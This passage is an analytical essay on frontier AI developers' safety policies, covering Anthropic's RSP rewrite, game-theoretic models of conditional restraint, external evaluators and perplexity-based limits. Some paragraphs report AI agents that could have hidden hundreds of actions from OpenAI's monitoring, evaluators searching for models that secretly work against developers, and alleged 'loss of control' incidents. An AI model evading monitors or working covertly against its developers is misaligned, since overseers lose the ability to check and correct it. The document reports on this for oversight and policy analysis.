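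Version 3.0 made the exception the main approach. Anthropic said it had previously promised to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In the new version, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved its promises of delay to an appendix about competitors. In April, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it might also pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

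### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. One was that it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain evidence was unlikely to do that.

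Anthropic's second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in the US federal government. Its third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to hold back until such protection exists could therefore mean stopping indefinitely.

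Anthropic says it could have solved the third problem by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also says the old RSP made it build better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is evidence that the strict promise worked while the company could meet its terms, so the case for the rewrite depends on the company being unable to meet the terms of the higher levels.

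Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, goes further than the company and says that getting one developer to pause alone was never a main goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, and to give governments tested practices to turn into law. The original 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, which he helped METR develop, already suggested an exception for a developer whose competitors were creating unacceptable risks. A developer using this exception was supposed to say openly that its own work was no longer safe.

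Karnofsky also argues that the old clause distorted Anthropic's judgement. He expected the next level of security to take so long to reach that the company might have to pause for years. Anyone deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold would know this and be under pressure to find that it hadn't. If he is right, a stricter pause clause can make a company less likely to admit that the clause applies. But another remedy is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

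Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. One reported that employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the pause clause. The critics argued that if Anthropic meant its promise to depend on its competitors, it could have said so, and that a promise it can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment.

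Karnofsky concedes that the policy gave that impression, but replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He also says he always expected a new kind of policy to change radically. He wants people to judge revisions on their merits instead of treating every loosening as dishonourable.

The wording of the policy supports the critics for 2023 but is more mixed for 2025. A recruit who read version 1.0 had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors didn't, because the company had considered and rejected competition as an excuse for continuing. Version 2.1 included an exception for cases where a competitor was passing a threshold, or about to, without adequate safeguards, so a careful reader had been warned. However, Anthropic rewrote the policy before that exception applied, writing in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has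 not yet arisen".

Changing a promise in advance does less harm than breaking it at the critical moment, because competitors and regulators have time to adjust their plans. Advance notice does little for people who have already acted on the promise, such as staff who joined because of the clause. The rewrite also gives outsiders a reason to expect that Anthropic will revise other promises when they become hard to keep. The remaining promises are easier to keep, so they may be easier to believe, but they restrain the company less.

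### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

The two promises of delay in Appendix A of version 3.4 concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if a year of ordinary progress was equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

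Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. The second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall rate of progress the same. A model that could help people make biological weapons, but could not automate AI research to this extent, would not trigger either promise of delay.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Ways out |
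|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, with clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as needed | One competitor falls short or can't prove its case; Anthropic makes the comparison itself |
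| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | The safeguard would cost Anthropic more; no promise of delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead needs clear evidence to take effect, but ends once the company stops believing that its lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, regards anything under two months as insignificant, and needs six months to finish its safeguards. If its competitors keep going at full speed, the promise ends after three months, with half the work done. Amodei says that American developers are usually within a few months of one another, so Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead for the promise to last.

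A competitor can also prolong the delay by hiding its progress. Anthropic is free to resume if the competitor shows that it is catching up, but without that evidence Anthropic may go on waiting while the competitor overtakes it. A competitor that wants to win therefore has a reason to be secretive.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, both firms advance at the pace of safety progress once the rival has caught up. Anthropic's policy would require the company to keep waiting after its rival caught up only if the conditions for the second promise were met at that point.

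Those conditions are demanding because the second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four careful competitors, each with an 80% chance of being able to prove that it is careful. If those chances are independent, Anthropic will have the evidence it needs about all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If even one competitor is careless and Anthropic judges it correctly, the chance is zero. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and says it will then use its best judgement.

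The third promise is much less demanding. It applies to models of any capability and covers safeguards that a competitor has already introduced and that Anthropic could copy without unusual expense. Such safeguards can spread between companies even if none of them would accept a long delay. But Anthropic would not have to copy a competitor's unusually expensive safeguard, even one that made models much safer.

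None of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay in the situation it gave as its reason for the rewrite. Suppose three developers are about to automate AI research at the same time, and one has weak safeguards. Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so it has not promised to wait, though it may still choose to.

If Anthropic thinks the risk across the industry is high but goes ahead in a case like this partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how its comparison with them affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument about competitors played a major part in the decision, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the veto described earlier.

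### What other developers reserve the right to do

OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps its requirements in force unless another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but it must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

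Without evidence about competitors, Anthropic can continue under its two promises of delay, but OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards in place. OpenAI also has to admit that it is making an exception, so a competitor or regulator would know that the rule had changed. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and a developer that wants to keep up has a reason to judge the added risk small.

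The least careful developer could also lead many others to weaken their protections. Suppose several companies adopted OpenAI's clause and a new competitor released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Each of those companies could in principle lower its own protections until they were only slightly better than the newcomer's. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this. But if each company considers only the small risk it would add by itself, they could all meet the condition and together make the danger much worse.

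In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's and gives Google DeepMind more freedom, because OpenAI must confirm a particular competitor's lapse and stay more protective than that competitor.

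Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If competitors' models already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet this condition. Its promise to stop development could then stop applying without Meta declaring an exception. Anthropic had ruled out this kind of reasoning in 2023, when it refused to count the effects of other companies' language models.

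### Programs that read each other

Conditional promises can in theory produce cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma that two players face only once. Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Instead of choosing a move, each player writes a computer program that will choose for it. The programs can read each other's text before they choose. Suppose both developers submit this program:

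*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, press on.*

The two programs match, so both hold back and each developer gets 3. If A submits a different program, B's program presses on, and A gets 1 if it also presses on or 0 if it holds back. Neither developer can gain by changing its program. The outcome doesn't depend on future rounds or on anyone punishing a breach, because each program responds to the other before either makes a move.

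Cooperation that depends on comparing two texts is fragile, since two programs with the same purpose would race if one had an extra comma. But the example shows that recognising another player's promise can be more useful than waiting for that player to act. Suppose two developers both adopt Anthropic's second promise, and neither has strong safeguards yet. Neither has to delay until the other has shown that it is careful, so both can continue indefinitely without breaking the promise. If each had promised to hold back as soon as the other made the same promise, both would have to hold back immediately.

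Caspar Oesterheld suggested a less fragile program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability, say 10%, it holds back without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and does whatever that program does. When two such programs face each other, the simulations may nest several layers deep, but eventually one of the simulated programs holds back without running another simulation. Every layer above it then does the same, so both developers hold back.

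If a developer always pressed on, Oesterheld's program would hold back only 10% of the time. The developer would average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than the 3 it could have had. A little unconditional restraint can break the deadlock in which each side waits for the other, and it requires little sacrifice. For a company, this might mean adopting a short delay or an expensive safeguard before any competitor has agreed to do the same.

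*A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010), gives a more general result. Conditional promises can be circular. If one developer promises to be slightly more careful than its rival and the rival promises the same, no pair of choices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues designed a set of commitments that refer to one another without this problem. They proved that in any two-player game these commitments can support every possible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee on its own. Each player can still choose to play the original game without committing.

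Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this result covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Two companies that both want a conditional agreement may therefore argue over its terms for a long time while they continue to race.

Safety frameworks have some of the features that make these results possible, since companies publish them and competitors read them. But in Tennenholtz's model, the program that a player reads will itself make the decision, and its author cannot change it afterwards. A company's executives interpret its framework, and its board can revise it.

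A's promise to hold back if B does protects A from being left behind, but it doesn't remove A's temptation to cheat. Once B has held back, A gets 5 by pressing on but only 3 by keeping its word. If A chooses after B can no longer react, its promise is credible only if breaking it carries a penalty of at least 2.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign it. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target. Suppose developers A and B can each sign an agreement to hold back, which a court would enforce if both signed. Unless both sign, they both press on and each get a payoff of 1.

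| | B signs | B doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A doesn't sign** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B signs, A gets 3 by signing instead of 1, and if B doesn't, A loses nothing by signing. The contract removes the risk of holding back alone, so A no longer needs any confidence in B to sign.

Neither developer signing is still an equilibrium, because a developer that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), in which the organiser promises to pay signers a small bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.2, a developer that signs alone gets 1.2 instead of 1, so signing is better whatever the other developer does. If both sign, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays no bonus.

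With more than two developers, they also have to decide how many must sign for the contract to take effect. If three companies are racing and two signatures are enough, each may prefer to be the one left out, free to race while the others wait. If all three must sign, nobody can take advantage of the others in this way, but any company can block the contract. A company that believes it is about to win would have a strong reason to refuse.

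Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry could supply the terms of such a contract. Anthropic says the best way to put them into practice is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. But its competitors have no agreement to sign, and the recommendations don't become binding on Anthropic however many companies accept them. A contract would also need a court or regulator able to enforce it in every country with a leading developer.

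### When a developer misjudges its rival

Tennenholtz's programs can read each other perfectly, but a real developer has to judge its rival from incomplete evidence. It may overlook the rival's restraint or see restraint where there is none.

Suppose A adopts a conditional policy and B knows that A will follow it. If B holds back, A recognises this with probability p and then holds back too. If B secretly presses on, A wrongly believes with probability f that B is holding back. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section.

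If B holds back, it gets 3 when A recognises its restraint and 0 when A doesn't, for an average of 3p. If B presses on, it gets 5 when it fools A and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f. B therefore holds back only if

3p ≥ 1 + 4f.

B's decision depends more on the chance that it can fool A (f) than on the chance that A recognises genuine restraint (p). It takes a rise of 0.04 in p to offset a rise of 0.03 in f. Even if B could never fool A, it would hold back only if A recognised genuine restraint at least a third of the time. If B could fool A more than half the time, it would press on even if A always recognised genuine restraint.

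A also has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. It can press on unless it finds proof that B is holding back, or hold back unless it finds proof that B has broken its promise. Suppose that when B holds back, A finds proof of this 40% of the time and misleading proof of a breach 2% of the time. When B presses on, A finds proof of the breach 40% of the time and misleading proof of restraint 2% of the time. Otherwise, the evidence is inconclusive.

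If A goes ahead unless B proves its restraint, p is 0.40 and f is 0.02. If A holds back unless it has proof of a breach, inconclusive evidence counts in B's favour, so p is 0.98 and f is 0.60. The last row of the table shows the case where A gets better at catching breaches and can prove 60% of them.

| A's policy | p | f | B's payoff if it holds back | B's payoff if it presses on | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
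| Press on unless restraint is proven | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.08 | Hold back |
| Hold back unless a breach is proven | 0.98 | 0.60 | 2.94 | 3.40 | Press on |
| Hold back unless a breach is proven, with better detection | 0.98 | 0.40 | 2.94 | 2.60 | Hold back |

With weak evidence, only the suspicious policy persuades B to hold back. Under the trusting policy, B presses on, and A still waits 60% of the time. But the suspicious policy doesn't achieve much either, because A can confirm B's restraint only 40% of the time and presses on in the other 60%. If B could prove its restraint only 30% of the time, its payoff from holding back would be 0.90, and it would press on instead.

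Once A can prove enough breaches, the trusting policy is much better for safety, because both developers hold back 98% of the time. With p at 0.98, B holds back if A can prove at least about 52% of breaches. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on whether it is easier to prove that a developer has kept its promise or broken it. Proving a breach may be easier, because one leaked record can show a secret training run, while showing that there was none could require access to all of a company's computers.

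A developer may have a selfish reason to demand strict proof. When A fails to recognise B's restraint, A presses on while B waits, and A gets 5 instead of 3. If the probability p that A recognises B's restraint is 0.40, A averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, so A has little reason to make that restraint easier to prove as long as B keeps holding back. If A can also decide what counts as "strong evidence", B may suspect that A will never be satisfied.

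The suspicious policy looks worse if the game is a stag hunt. In the version used earlier, pressing on alone is worth 2, so the condition becomes 3p ≥ 1 + f. A trusting A can then secure B's restraint even with the weak evidence in the second row, because B gets 2.94 by holding back and 1.60 by pressing on. If B were certain that A would hold back whatever happened, B would hold back too. But if A insists on proof and B can provide it only 30% of the time, B gets 0.90 by holding back and 1.02 by pressing on. A's conditional policy would then cause a race that an unconditional promise would have prevented.

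Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is closer to the suspicious policy, although the company doesn't promise to go ahead when it lacks proof. OpenAI's clause is closer to the trusting one, but OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than those of the developer that triggered the clause. That is better for the public than removing the safeguards altogether, but it makes the response a weaker deterrent.

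Suppose OpenAI still slows itself down after catching a rival in a breach, so the rival gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get in an all-out race. The rival's average payoff from pressing on rises to 5f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 3f. With p at 0.98, OpenAI would then need to prove about 69% of breaches instead of 52%. A developer that wants to stay careful after a rival has cheated needs better evidence, or some other way to reduce the payoff from cheating.

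## How outsiders check whether promises are kept

A developer that promises to hold back if its rivals do needs to know how capable the rivals' models are, whether their safeguards work, how they use their models internally and what they are training now. Outsiders can see only part of this.

| What to check | What anyone can see | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How well released models perform | How well unreleased models perform |
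| Safeguards | Whether users can get round a released model's screening | Protection against theft, and who is exempt from screening |
| Internal use | What the company chooses to report | Activity logs, monitoring records and conversations with staff |
| Training in progress | Announcements, sometimes weeks late | Computing records and partly trained models |

Outsiders often need to know about unreleased models to judge a developer's progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from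 a single jump.

### Two studies of published documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked eight promises that 16 companies had made to the US government. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The promises ranged from testing models for dangerous capabilities to protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

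The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights. They averaged 17% across its three indicators, and 11 of the 16 companies earned no points.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Some signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores can also be too generous, because a company could earn the point for insider threats by describing an ineffective programme. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues suggest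 that companies report on their progress six months after making such promises, partly to answer that question.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what 12 companies' safety frameworks commit them to. The researchers, from SaferAI, an AI risk management group, used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

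| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

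Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific over time without clearly explaining why. Unless a company publishes a record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

Anthropic publishes a record of changes to its safety policy, including several that loosened it. In October 2024 the company began to allow six months of improvements to a trained model between full assessments, instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models that needed them. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The company published its reasoning for this last change, so outsiders can assess it. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the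 main danger came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards on a model already in use.

The scores depend on the criteria the researchers chose, which other experts might weight differently. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also led the work that proposed the underlying standard. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful company with a vague one.

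Neither study could show whether a company had skipped an evaluation or used a dangerous model internally before its safeguards were ready, because a study of company documents can count only the incidents that companies write about. The public knows about the late evaluations in the first year of Anthropic's policy because Anthropic reported them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

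### Outside reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report, even if the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't ask for one, when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic's promises about competitors use the same definition of "highly capable."

Reviewers receive Anthropic's report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment. They publish their own assessment of Anthropic's reasoning and of whether its redactions were justified. They can't disclose confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

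The outside review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before it goes to the board, and Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. One test is whether automation has doubled the speed of AI progress, and in November 2026 the result was close. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. But METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been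 unusually slow, which matters because Anthropic's test uses the fastest earlier period of sustained progress for comparison.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said on November 5 that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the RSP (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If Anthropic decided it had crossed the threshold, it would have to get an external review of any heavily redacted report on the model, and its promises to delay could apply. Karnofsky had worried that consequences like these would create pressure to find that a model was still below a threshold.

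Anthropic has allowed outside reviews without being required to. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the nonpublic material it had seen included evidence from its previous review, for which Anthropic had supplied five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions.

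That verdict is good evidence that a reviewer can disagree with Anthropic in public, but the RSP does not require the company to change its plans when one does. METR also relies on developers for access. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. If METR wants to keep that access, it has some reason to soften its criticism.

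Anthropic also promises to commission an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, disclosed its redactions and shared the full text with at least 200 employees. But the policy limits this review to procedure, so a badly reasoned Risk Report could pass. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

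### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could find problems that a company leaves out of its reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators access close to an employee's, but the access evaluators have received so far varies widely.

OpenAI piloted an outside review of its AI monitoring system in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher for three weeks. The researchers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

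Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

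Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has also encouraged staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

| Evaluators | Staff and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators revealing it |
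| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks at first | Selected models, test results and safety documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Its own assessments, without Anthropic's approval and with redactions only in narrow categories |

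Critics say OpenAI has not given evaluators the access Altman promised, and on the wording of the promise they are right. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious omission for judging whether the company keeps its promises.

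OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also says that evaluators may ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Some limits are reasonable, since evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, and even employees don't see everything.

Whether evaluators can choose what to examine may matter more. Suppose a developer has ten training runs under way and has broken its promise in one of them. An evaluator who examines that run will spot the breach 90% of the time. If the developer chooses which run the evaluator sees, the evaluator will never find the breach. If the evaluator picks one run at random, it has a 9% chance of finding the breach, and if it picks six, it has a 54% chance. In the previous section's example, a developer that trusted its rival had to be able to prove about 52% of breaches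 to keep the rival honest.

An employee who knew about the breach could tell the evaluator which run to look at. But if someone at OpenAI who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That rule might keep a worried employee from saying anything. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they also worked closely with outside investigators on the Hugging Face inquiry.

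Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to its promise. The company's first choice of embedded evaluator was less convincing. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and agreed to pay for its work, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

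Good access for evaluators doesn't guarantee that anyone else will see the evidence. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress drew on 11 weeks of work under an earlier agreement, which included interviews and access to data on unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the findings harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

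A rival deciding whether to hold back has to trust both the evaluator and the access it was given. The redactions allowed under METR's newer agreement cover customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. That should leave METR freer to publish, but redacting architecture details could still hide important evidence about how fast a model is improving.

### Perplexity as a common measure

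Developers could share a measurement of their progress without letting competitors into their offices. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Language models do most of their early learning by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. To measure perplexity, testers show a model N tokens of text that it hasn't seen before and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that really came next. The log-perplexity is

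L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and the perplexity is e to the power of L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

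Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody would cross until they could monitor their models better. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

A limit based on perplexity would be simpler to check than many existing thresholds. Anthropic admits that its definition of automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Testers can calculate perplexity before a model is finished or released, regardless of how much of the research AI has done. But for now each developer measures the perplexity of its own models. To verify the result, a rival would have to run the test itself or trust an evaluator that had done so.

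Developers' scores are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200 (the sum of −ln pᵢ over the tokens). One divides the text into 250 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.8. The other divides it into 200 tokens and gets 1.0, which looks worse. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.2 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte.

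Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other developers might need to use bits per byte and different test texts.

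The choice of text also matters, because a model trained on code like OpenAI's may do well on OpenAI's test without being better at other things. If the developers share a test text, one of them could train on it and get a misleadingly good score. But if each keeps its own text secret, the others can't check the result. An independent evaluator could hold the text and test everyone's models.

Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because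 OpenAI changed how it divided text into tokens during those years, and its chart may not account for the change.

Scores will also become harder to interpret as they fall. No model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.65, the same step removes two thirds. Developers could therefore agree on a limit of 0.70 without knowing how large a reduction in avoidable error it represents.

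### Would publishing scores make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between two fully hostile teams. When the teams learned everyone's capability, the leader's safety level changed from 0.5 to the size of its lead, and the race became more dangerous on average. In this model, publishing capability scores would make a leader that is 0.1 ahead less careful and a leader that is 0.7 ahead more careful.

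According to Amodei, American developers are usually close together, so the first case is more likely. But they already learn a lot about one another from released models, so perplexity scores might not change their behaviour much. If developers can change speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the scores could help sustain restraint by exposing hidden leads.

Developers that agreed on a limit could reduce the danger by sharing less information. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and two developers are at 0.72 and 0.78. If they publish their scores, the developer at 0.78 learns that it is behind and may cut corners to catch up. If an evaluator announces only that both are above 0.70, each knows that the other has kept its promise but not who is ahead.

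If companies reported only a yes or no, outside researchers would lose the trend that made OpenAI's figures useful to them. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if nobody can compare them between companies yet, because the change from one model to the next shows how quickly a company is improving. He thinks Anthropic may have to wait until December 14, when the restrictions on what it can say after its stock-market listing end. Even then, investors might ask in court why the prospectus left the scores out.

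## How regulators and companies respond to each other

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent stricter laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of why firms voluntarily cut pollution. In their model, citizens who want a stricter law have to organise and lobby for it. If firms cut pollution enough beforehand, the further improvement from a law may not be worth the effort of lobbying, so no law is passed.

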